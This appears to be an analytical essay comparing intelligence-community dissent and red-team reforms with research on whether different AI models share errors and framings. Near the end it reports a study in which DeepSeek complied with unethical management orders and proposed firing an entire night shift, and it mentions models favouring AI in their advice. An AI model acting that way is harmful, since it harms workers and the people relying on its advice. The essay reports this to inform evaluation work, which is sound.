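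The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) compared the estimate with what investigators found after the invasion. The findings showed that the State Department was right to dissent on the nuclear programme, and that both dissenting departments were right about the tubes. However, the State Department had not dissented from the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong.

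The State Department's dissent was right but had little effect. It appeared in the key judgements at the front of the classified estimate, so members of Congress could find it. But the public version, released three days later, said only that "most analysts" thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, without naming the State Department or giving its reasons. On 7 October President George W. Bush, the son of the former CIA director, told an audience in Cincinnati that the evidence pointed to a revived nuclear programme. Both houses of Congress had authorised war by 11 October. Many members had other reasons for their vote, so a more prominent dissent might not have changed the result.

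The estimate also fits the pattern of framing capture. In its 2004 report, the Senate intelligence committee blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. Analysts tended to explain missing evidence as concealment, much as Team B had done with Soviet submarine detection. So the same error can occur both in a rival report and in an official one with dissents attached.

The official estimate had one advantage over the Pentagon briefing. The agencies had put their names to particular judgements, so investigators could check each one and establish who had been right. Their findings helped reformers but came too late to affect the decision.

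### What the reformers changed

Congress responded by building alternatives into the official process. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies. Section 1017 requires the director to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis, or "red-team analysis", where appropriate. Other sections provide for someone to review the quality of finished reports and someone to hear analysts' complaints about political pressure.

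The director's office turned these duties into written standards in 2007, in Intelligence Community Directive 203. It replaced the text in 2015 and made technical amendments in 2022. The 2015 version has nine standards for analytic work. Four of them bear directly on the failures over Iraq:

- Analysts describe the quality and credibility of their sources.
- They express uncertainty clearly, using a fixed scale on which "likely", for example, means 55% to 80%.
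- They separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements.
- They consider alternative explanations, especially where the uncertainty is large or a mistake would be costly.

The Senate committee had recommended something similar in 1978, when it urged that estimates state differences of judgement openly, along with the assumptions and evidence behind them. The 2002 Iraq estimate recorded the main disagreements, but the public version omitted the reasons for them.

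These reforms keep a single assessment and put the rival explanations inside it. This avoids a second report that nobody has vetted. But the analysts who hold the main view often write the alternatives too, unlike in Israel's military intelligence, where a separate unit argues against the prevailing view. An analyst who can't imagine that Iraq has no weapons may write a weak version of that possibility and still formally meet the standard.

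Written standards also don't protect the people who apply them. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, concluded that Venezuela's government probably was not directing the gang Tren de Aragua's operations in the United States. This contradicted a claim the Trump administration had used to justify deportations. The following month Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, while critics saw the dismissals as punishment for an unwelcome finding. Whichever side is right, a body accountable for its assessment is accountable to someone who can replace its members.

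### Who picks the members and who sees the result

A single assessment therefore moves much of the power to choose between analyses from the minister who reads the reports to whoever appoints the panel and words its question. If the minister appoints the panel, she may lose very little of that power. Both American cases show how much these choices matter. The advisory board wanted a bleaker view of Soviet aims, and the exercise it had pressed for used a team known to hold one. Wolfowitz bypassed the Pentagon's own intelligence agency and gave the work on Iraq to people who reported to him or to the policy office. By contrast, the technical B Teams had narrower questions and members chosen for technical knowledge, and their work was the most useful part of the 1976 exercise.

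Who read the assessments mattered as much as who wrote them. In 1976 the public saw only leaked fragments of a secret report. In 2002 the White House heard criticism of the agencies that they could not answer, and the public read an estimate that reduced the best-supported dissent to the word "most". Several of these failures would have been less serious if the same readers had seen both views in full and at the same time.

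This makes the ministry's choice between three reports and one less stark, because a panel could read A, B and C separately and still issue one signed assessment with the original reports attached. The panel would then need to present dissents as carefully as its conclusion. If its economist objects that closing schools will leave hospital shifts unfilled, the minister needs to see that objection, with its reasons and the economist's name, before she reads that most members favour closure.

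## Whether different AI models make different mistakes

If advisers A, B and C all recommend closing the schools, a panel that reads their reports separately has reason to be reassured only if the three would have made different mistakes. Engineers faced the same problem decades ago, when they began running critical equipment on several versions of one program.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

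The method is called N-version programming, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates it to 1978. Several programmers work separately from one specification, all their programs run at once, and the system uses the majority output. If one of three programs has a bug, the other two outvote it. Writing everything several times was expensive, so the method was used mostly in safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code, people have started experimenting with multiple versions again because language models write programs so cheaply.

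The calculation behind the method assumed that separately written programs fail independently. If each of two programs fails once in 1,000 runs, both would fail together once in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1984 and published the full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases to count as finished. The researchers ran all 27 on the same million randomly generated cases and compared every output with that of a program they had already tested heavily.

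Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together on only about 127 cases.

The programmers made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the program works with limited precision. More than one checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. A preliminary analysis found every common fault at both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others. A later analysis by Brilliant, Knight and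 Leveson (1990) suggests that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent such overlaps.

The experiment covered one small program written by students, and some supporters of N-version programming attacked it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing their work. The original paper concluded only that several versions may be less reliable together than the independence calculation predicts, not that they are useless.

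### Why separate work does not make errors independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how such overlaps can arise without any copying. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programmers picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

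P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The same formula applies to AI models that answer questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a randomly chosen model gets each easy question wrong with probability 0.02 and each hard one with probability 0.38. The average error rate is 0.20, so if errors were independent, two models would both be wrong on 0.20² = 0.04 of the questions. The true figure is (0.02² + 0.38²) / 2 = 0.072. The extra 0.032 is the variance of the error probability across questions, 0.18².

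The two models' errors have a correlation of 0.2 only because some inputs are harder than others, but someone who saw only the results might blame shared training data. Even that correlation limits a panel of any size to the equivalent of five models with independent errors. In Eckhardt and Lee's analysis, errors are independent only if every input is equally hard, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

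When failures are rare, combining several versions can help far less than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, using five software versions cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, while independence predicts a factor of more than 100,000. A majority vote can also be wrong more often than a single model. If 60% of models would get a question wrong, one model picked at random fails 60% of the time, but a majority of three fails 65% of the time, and larger panels fail even more often.

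In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the formula to versions written by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, θ₁ and θ₂, so the formula becomes:

P(both fail) = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose a second method has an error rate of 0.38 on the questions that are easy for the first and 0.02 on the hard ones. Each method is still wrong on 20% of questions, but both are wrong on 0.02 × 0.38 = 0.0076 of them, well below the 0.04 that independence predicts.

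This is the best theoretical argument for a panel of structurally different models. An outbreak simulation may be poor at predicting how parents behave, while records of past closures may be a good guide to it. But the formula only shows that such a benefit is possible, and some questions may be hard for every method. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. AI developers who tune their models on the same public tests may face a similar trade-off.

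### What AI models get wrong together

Models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong option at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on 12,032 other questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

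Two models were more likely to give the same wrong answers if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A ministry that replaces two weak models with two strong ones will see fewer mistakes, but both models may make a larger share of those that remain.

Random choice is a low standard of comparison, because exams often include a tempting wrong answer that many people would probably choose too. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked at random. Shared mistakes presumably don't account for all of that 20%, because a good recruiter would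 also have rejected some of those applicants.

Different models can make very similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.771. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes. By the standard formula, three models with that average correlation are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.771) = 1.18 independent models. Averaging their forecasts would remove about 15% of the error variance, compared with 67% for three independent models.

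Part of this correlation comes from the events themselves. Suppose three forecasters each have excellent, separate evidence that something has a 30% chance of happening, and it happens. All three have an error of −0.7, although none of them misjudged the chance. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. This suggests that the models' errors are more correlated than people's, but only if the questions in the human studies were about as unpredictable as the ones the models answered.

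*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) studied panels of models that grade text. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

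A test of legal knowledge produced similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The table compares the majority vote with the best single model in this test and in three by Kohli.

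| Test | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first collection (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The 15 models that Manrique and colleagues tested averaged only about 75% on their own, and a majority vote beat 11 of them, so their conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. A ministry that knew nothing about the models would have gained by voting, just as the CDC gained by combining pandemic forecasts. But the models ranked in much the same order across the ten areas of law, so scores on earlier legal questions could probably have identified a strong one. A ministry that has such scores has less reason to give weaker models a vote.

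### Questions that defeat every model

For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. That is the highest score anyone could have reached by choosing among the models' answers, because every model was wrong on the other five questions.

Chen turned this into a general limit, which *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026) explains. If β is the co-failure rate, the share of questions on which every model is wrong, then:

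accuracy ≤ 1 − β

The limit applies to every method that returns one of the models' answers, including votes and routers (programs that choose which model answers each question). It does not apply to methods that can produce a new answer, such as averaging forecasts or having one model write a report after reading the others' answers.

Correlations between pairs of models are not enough to work out β. Consider two panels of three models, X, Y and Z, that each answer four questions:

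| Question | Wrong in the first panel | Wrong in the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | X and Y | X |
| 3 | X and Z | Y |
| 4 | Y and Z | Z |

In both panels, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on exactly one, so every pairwise correlation between their errors is zero. Yet the co-failure rate is 0% in the first panel and 25% in the second. A perfect router would therefore score 100% with the first panel and 75% with the second, while a majority vote would score 25% with the first and 75% with the second. A low co-failure rate helps little unless someone can tell which model to believe.

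Evaluation errors can inflate the co-failure rate. In June 2026 Chen reported that 67 models from 21 providers had all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions, a rate of 5.2%. By September, an audit had traced 16 of those misses to grading defects and the other to a truncated answer. Some reference answers, such as "x=5", were in a form that no response could match. The corrected rate is zero, and the best single model scored 98.8%.

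Chen's other results changed in the same way. In June, every model seemed to fail 10 of 79 science questions asked without their multiple-choice options, but most of those ten made no sense without the options. At least one model was right on each of the 54 questions that did make sense without them. The only question that every model still failed was one of 124 in MMLU-Pro, a general test, and human raters found it ambiguous.

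The Colombian questions show a similar pattern. Of the five that every model got wrong, one required a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous and one depended on a disputed doctrine. In the other two, the correct answer was a "both" or "none" option. When every model gets a question wrong, it makes sense to check the question first.

These corrections support consulting several models, since some model in the panel nearly always gives the right answer, at least on exam questions. The difficulty is then choosing that answer. On the mathematics questions, always choosing correctly would have added only 1.2 points to the best model's score. In the Colombian test, it would have added 7.9 points, but the vote lost 6.2 points.

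The earlier finding that a diverse panel of about equally good models beats Self-MoA also comes from Chen's June paper. Using six models that scored between 74% and 86.5%, Chen compared votes among three different models with votes among three answers from the best one. The mixed panels scored 2.7 points higher on average and led in all 60 random splits of the data. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and at 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model. But in 455 panels of three whose members Chen had not matched for quality, the vote usually did worse than the panel's best member. These figures predate the audit, so they are less secure than the ceiling, which follows from logic alone.

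### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Eckhardt and Lee's formula makes all these correlations harder to interpret. If differences in difficulty are enough to make errors overlap, the overlap doesn't show that the models share a flaw. Zinner (2026) tried to separate these two explanations in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a study published by the research site Future Shock.

The study drew on past results from 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median agreement between two models, corrected for chance, was 0.498. Zinner then fitted a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. After this adjustment, most of the shared failure disappeared, and the median correlation between two models' remaining errors was −0.018. The comparison covers only pairs of models with enough questions in common, about 4% of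 all pairs.

Zinner also gave 1,500 new questions to ten models. After the adjustment, a small overlap of 0.068 remained between models from different families. This is consistent with the earlier figure, a median from a much larger and patchier collection. In both cases, little overlap is left that a shared flaw could explain. The groups of models that failed together hardly matched the companies that made them, so counting vendors would have been a poor way to count independent models.

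Kohli reached almost the opposite conclusion. If the nine judges had made their errors independently, at the same individual rates, their vote would have scored about 94% on the first set of sentences, 22 points higher than it did. Question difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the questions more finely.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Kohli and Zinner measured difficulty differently. Kohli counts a question as hard if the 100 people disagree about it. Zinner infers difficulty from the models' own results, so a question that many models miss counts as hard. Suppose every chatbot has learned from the same mistaken article about school closures, while most people know better. Under Kohli's method, a question on that topic would be easy, and the joint failure would count as a shared blind spot. Zinner's method would rate the same question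 as hard, and adjusting for difficulty would then remove the joint failure from the results.

Zinner's result is therefore good evidence against strong extra ties between typical pairs of models, but it can't rule out a flaw that nearly all of them share. Kohli's method also has a weakness, because people can easily agree on something that is hard for a machine. The answer key may also have exaggerated the models' errors. About half of the mistakes shared by all nine models came from answering "contradiction" too often, which could reflect a stricter reading of that word than most people's.

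Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, took a more practical approach and asked how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing models that each accept only 15% of false claims reduces it to 6.8%.

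Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, using small classifiers called probes to read each model's judgement of a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. For a ministry, this suggests testing particular pairs of models instead of assuming that two companies' models will make different mistakes.

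These results don't settle what causes the correlation, since the formula holds whether the correlation comes from difficulty or from a shared flaw. But Gorbett and colleagues offer a test for shared errors that needs no answer key. One asks each model separately whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If two models accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake, because the claims can't both be true. The ministry could run this test with "closing schools will leave hospitals with fewer nurses on shift" and "closing schools will not leave hospitals with fewer nurses on shift". The test misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

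### When the cause of a shared failure matters

Why several models make the same mistake may not matter to someone about to act on their answer. Knight and Leveson said of their own programs that simultaneous failures matter in operation, whatever the reason for them. If three simulations underestimate hospital admissions because outbreaks are hard to predict, the hospitals overflow just as they would if the simulations shared a bug.

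In either case, the danger is trusting agreement too much. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. A minister who assumed the judges were independent would therefore expect a unanimous panel to be wrong once in 10,000 cases instead of about once in 11. Zinner's adjustment would have changed the explanation for that error rate but not the rate itself.

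The cause matters more when the ministry decides what to do about the problem. If nobody can predict the outbreak well, the ministry needs better evidence or a plan that still works if the forecast is wrong. If the chatbots learned from the same articles, adviser C's records may help. If every adviser received the same wrong hospital figures, adding advisers won't help until someone corrects the figures. Zinner's tests of shared wrong evidence were mostly inconclusive, but in a separate stress test with severely conflicting instructions, joint failures became about 4.3 times as common.

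A question's difficulty also depends on the method used to answer it, as Littlewood and Miller's formula shows. Estimating how many nurses would stay home may be hard for every chatbot but routine for an economic model with staffing records. So even if chatbots fail together mostly because the questions are hard, a different kind of model could still prevent some of those failures. The AI studies here can't show how many, because they compared language models only with one another.

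The ministry would struggle to measure whether its own advisers fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish whether separately written programs fail independently when failures have to be extremely rare. The ministry's advisers would fail more often than flight software, but the ministry has far fewer cases to learn from. Suppose two advisers are each badly wrong on one major decision in ten. If they failed independently, both would be wrong on one decision in 100. If the true figure were five in 100, the ministry would need about a hundred decisions with known outcomes to notice. It could test the advisers more often on smaller questions, such as next week's admissions, but the results might be a poor guide to how they would fail on a school closure.

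## Whether different AI models frame open questions differently

The ministry can check whether its advisers make the same errors in forecasting next week's hospital admissions, because the true number will be known. The question "What should we do about schools?" has no single correct answer to check against. Two chatbots could make quite different mistakes on exam questions and still both treat a school closure as a matter of hospital beds. To learn whether a second chatbot raises considerations the first left out, researchers have to compare what models write when several answers are reasonable.

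### What counts as a different frame

Suppose two chatbots describe the school decision like this:

| Part of the frame | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Slow the outbreak | Keep hospitals staffed |
| Options | Open, partly closed, closed | Closed, with childcare for nurses |
| People affected | Patients | Patients, nurses, pupils |
| Measure | Deaths | Deaths and lost lessons |

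Two chatbots can frame the ministry's question differently and both recommend closure. They can also frame it the same way and disagree about whether to close or stay open. Most studies compare conclusions, which is easier than comparing frames. To compare frames, somebody has to decide whether "keep hospitals staffed" and "prevent a shortage of nurses" are the same problem.

A checklist is one way to score frames. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) includes guidelines for coding news about climate change, with yes-or-no items such as whether an article mentions a solution, and whether it names anyone who causes the problem, suffers from it or benefits. An official could fill in the same checklist for two AI reports. But it wouldn't record who suffers, so a report that names only patients and one that names only pupils would both get a "yes" on that item.

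Comparing the items themselves avoids this. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) describes a test for whether one list of criteria contains something that another lacks. The judge compares two items by the feature they refer to, the context, the reason, the purpose and the stakes. For an employee whose company dumps waste illegally, "seek help outside the company" and "report to a regulator or the press" count as the same item. In a case of market manipulation, the possibility that whistleblowing might lead to stronger laws counts as a new item. Of the methods here, this one comes closest to what the ministry needs.

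Using a chatbot as the judge would be risky. *Framing Migration News with LLMs* (2026) found that human coders sometimes revised their judgements after reading a model's reasoning about an article's framing. The judge's own frame could therefore determine which differences the ministry notices.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The largest study of similarity in models' answers scored it automatically instead. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations. They gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 25 of which appear in the main paper, and each model answered each query 50 times. Another program turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two answers score close to 1 if the program treats them as nearly the same.

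When one model answered the same query 50 times, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to unrelated queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases in descriptions of phone cases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not bring real diversity if the models share training data and methods.

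Those figures look less dramatic after a reanalysis. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two sensible answers to the same query share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they looked only at pairs that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lower end of the range Jiang and colleagues reported between models.

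Some convergence remains under this stricter comparison. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with about 61% of all same-query pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

Counting ideas gives a clearer picture than the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues had described the metaphors for time as two visible clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what each metaphor compared time to. Of 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver. Some answers offered several metaphors, and the labels covered 35 other comparisons. Of the original models' answers, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving.

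People may use the river comparison just as often, since it goes back to Heraclitus. Neither team measured how varied human answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues collected supposedly human answers in a small pilot but dropped them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Writing a metaphor is also very different from making a ministerial decision. Two long reports on school closures could score as nearly identical even though only one has a sentence about nurses' childcare, and that sentence could matter more than everything the reports share.

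### The same fashionable advice

A study of business strategy is closer to the ministry's situation. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina published it in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026, and the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* summarises it. The researchers asked seven leading models to choose between two options on each of seven strategic questions, such as whether a company should offer something distinctive or compete on low cost, and whether it should automate its workers' jobs or use technology to support the workers.

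On most questions, the models favoured the same side whatever the company's circumstances. They preferred distinctive products, support for workers and long-term plans, even where short-term measures might decide whether the company survived. The researchers called this "trendslop" and attributed it to the positive associations that words like "augmentation" have in the models' training text. The models differed notably on only one question, whether to explore new opportunities or exploit existing strengths. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that the study ran 15,000 simulations and that rewording the prompt often did not change the preference.

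This mainly shows that the models share conclusions, because the researchers supplied both options. But when the researchers didn't force a choice, the models often recommended doing both at once. The researchers treat that as a trap, since mixed strategies can leave a company without clear priorities. It could also be a reasonable objection to the either-or question, but a ministry that got the same answer from every chatbot would still have only one way of framing the decision.

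Cody Collier's test of everyday advice is weaker evidence for the same pattern. Neely (2026) reports in *When every AI model gives the same advice* that Collier recorded 127,918 answers from 65 models made by 30 companies. The models named *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time when asked for a book that would change the user's life, and recommended computer science 90% of the time when asked what to study. When Collier told them to avoid the obvious answer, they switched to the same second choice. An independent recount produced slightly different figures but the same pattern. However, the questions were short and included no personal details, and some of the agreement may reflect sound advice. For example, 98% of the answers that named somewhere to put $10,000 recommended an index fund, as many human advisers would.

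The best evidence of a shared *frame* comes from personal advice. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares the advice that models from four developers gave on 11,565 online posts with the highest-rated human reply to each. One post described a partner who tracked the writer's location and restricted her friendships. The top human reply called this "textbook abuse" and told her to leave. The model's reply asked whether she had tried talking openly about how his behaviour made her feel. The two replies frame the problem differently, which leads to different options.

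The models also used therapeutic words such as "boundaries" and "healing" fairly evenly across all topics, while people saved them for some topics. Relative to its average, their use varied across topics by 0.39 for the models and 0.99 for people. Three of the four models were small, and the online community rewarded blunt replies, so its advice is not a neutral standard. Still, the finding suggests that adding a head teacher to a panel of chatbots might contribute more than adding another chatbot. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that various models also shared a tendency to rank AI first among the options when users asked for advice in different fields.

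### Different conclusions from the same options

Other studies found large differences between models. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions* describes a test of eight models on one workplace dilemma, how to respond to a colleague who may be impaired while doing a responsible job. The researchers varied the profession, the risk, the evidence and the duty to report, and asked each model to choose between handling the matter informally and escalating it. Mistral never recommended formal escalation, even where patients or passengers might be in danger. But when the researchers switched it to a reasoning mode in a high-stakes aviation case, it recommended immediate escalation, which suggests that changing a setting can matter as much as changing the vendor.

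The models also differ on nuclear policy, though not along national lines. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In crises that could escalate, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. A ministry that picks one American and one Chinese model for variety may therefore get two that behave alike.

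How much the models differed also depended on the subject. Jensen and colleagues compared all 28 possible pairs of models in each of four areas:

| Decision | Pairs with a statistically significant difference |
|---|---|
| How far to escalate a crisis | 27 of 28 |
| Whether to join an arms-control agreement | 10 of 28 |
| How strongly to oppose another state's nuclear programme | 5 of 28 |
| Whether to seek nuclear weapons | 0 of 28 |

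Escalation had 76 scenarios and the other areas had 25 each, which made small differences easier to detect in escalation. Part of the contrast between escalation and the other areas may therefore be due to sample size.

Many of the answers were also unstable. The researchers ran every prompt five times, with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. If the ministry asks two chatbots once each and gets different answers, it can't tell whether the vendors' models differ or whether either chatbot would have answered differently if asked again.

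A model's recommendations also depend on which country it advises. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), which tested older models, found that the Chinese model Qwen2 72B was generally the most likely to recommend intervention, but a Llama model was more likely to do so when advising the United Kingdom.

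All three studies gave the models a fixed list of options. They show that changing the model can change the choice, but the models could not suggest anything outside the list, such as a private phone call to the other government.

### Differences that reach the frame

INSEAD's researchers also noticed that the models raised different considerations. ChatGPT based its advice on company policy and established process, and DeepSeek focused on liability and fitness for duty. In low-risk cases, Gemini emphasised openness and workplace culture. This suggests that the models differed in what they treated as a good outcome, although INSEAD's article gives no counts of these themes. Still, the advice from all the models depended most on the risk of physical harm, and an explicit duty to report made little difference once that risk was clear.

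Models' answers can also differ on whose interests should take priority. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) reports five models' answers to a questionnaire on business ethics. All five models' answers treated social responsibility and profit as compatible, but they differed sharply on whether shareholders' interests should come first. Claude's answers strongly rejected putting shareholders first, while those from Llama, an American model, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one, accepted it.

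That is a real difference in one part of the frame, but the questionnaire had already raised the issue, so the result doesn't show that Llama would leave workers out of an answer to an open question. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) has the same limit. In that study, models from four developers scored how far they agreed with each other's policy statements, and a model can agree with a point it would never have raised.

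*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) describes a test of flawed management briefs that gives the clearest sign that switching to another vendor's model can expose a bad frame. When the goals contradicted each other, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek still recommended a course of action. When the assumptions were impossible, Gemini and Claude refused to continue and asked for clarification, while DeepSeek noticed some of the contradictions but accepted the assumptions anyway. Only DeepSeek complied with unethical orders, and it proposed firing an entire night shift. A manager who relied on DeepSeek alone would have learned much less about what was wrong with the briefs.

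There were only a few such briefs, and the researchers had planted the flaws. A contradiction is visible on the page, unlike a missing consideration such as nurses' childcare. Changing vendors also gives little protection against a loaded question. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), all seven models tested shifted their answers towards the political assumptions built into a question.

### Does the prompt matter more than the vendor?

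To compare the effects of wording and model choice, researchers have to separate both from chance. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) sets out a method that calculates three standard deviations for each question: across ten runs of one model with the same prompt, across 30 wordings given to that model, and across the average answers of different models. If the spread across wordings is wider than the spread across models, rewording the question changes the answer more than switching models does.

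Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, made a similar comparison. They asked 12 models what one could do with a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and running each one 100 times. They then estimated how much of the variation came from each source:

| Source of variation | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
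|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Chance differences between runs | 11% | 34% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |

The prompt affected originality almost as much as the model did, but this result depends heavily on which models and prompts the researchers compared. The models ranged from a small one to the leading systems of late 2025, and four of the ten prompts made only minor changes, such as added spelling mistakes. Both choices probably made the model's influence look larger relative to the prompt's. The scores also rate how unusual the ideas were, so two models could get the same originality score with entirely different lists.

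Schaeffer and colleagues tested reworded prompts on their metaphor task. They told the model in one prompt to act as a poet known for startling images, and in another to avoid whatever most language models would write. Among the answers they could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34%. The effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance. Yao's occupational roles did better, perhaps because a job gives a model specific concerns to address, while "be original" only rules answers out. In the study of corporate responsibility, describing a company's culture also changed the answers substantially.

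Giving the models more facts had mixed effects. Neely reports that specific details about the user's situation shifted the answers in Collier's test, but in the strategy study even detailed company descriptions reduced the models' biases only modestly. None of these studies compared a chatbot with a model that uses a different method, such as adviser A's simulation.

Changing the prompt takes little effort, so the ministry should probably start by giving one good chatbot several roles, then use another vendor's chatbot to challenge the brief.

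### What a panel adds to the list

The ministry most needs to know whether a panel of language models, working on a real decision, lists relevant considerations that each member alone would omit. These studies did not measure that, and neither similarity scores nor forced choices can establish it.

To test this directly, researchers could give several chatbots the brief from a past decision and ask each for the problem, the options, the people affected and the measures. Human judges who haven't seen any model's reasoning could then apply the five-part test to the lists, counting only the items that experienced officials consider relevant.

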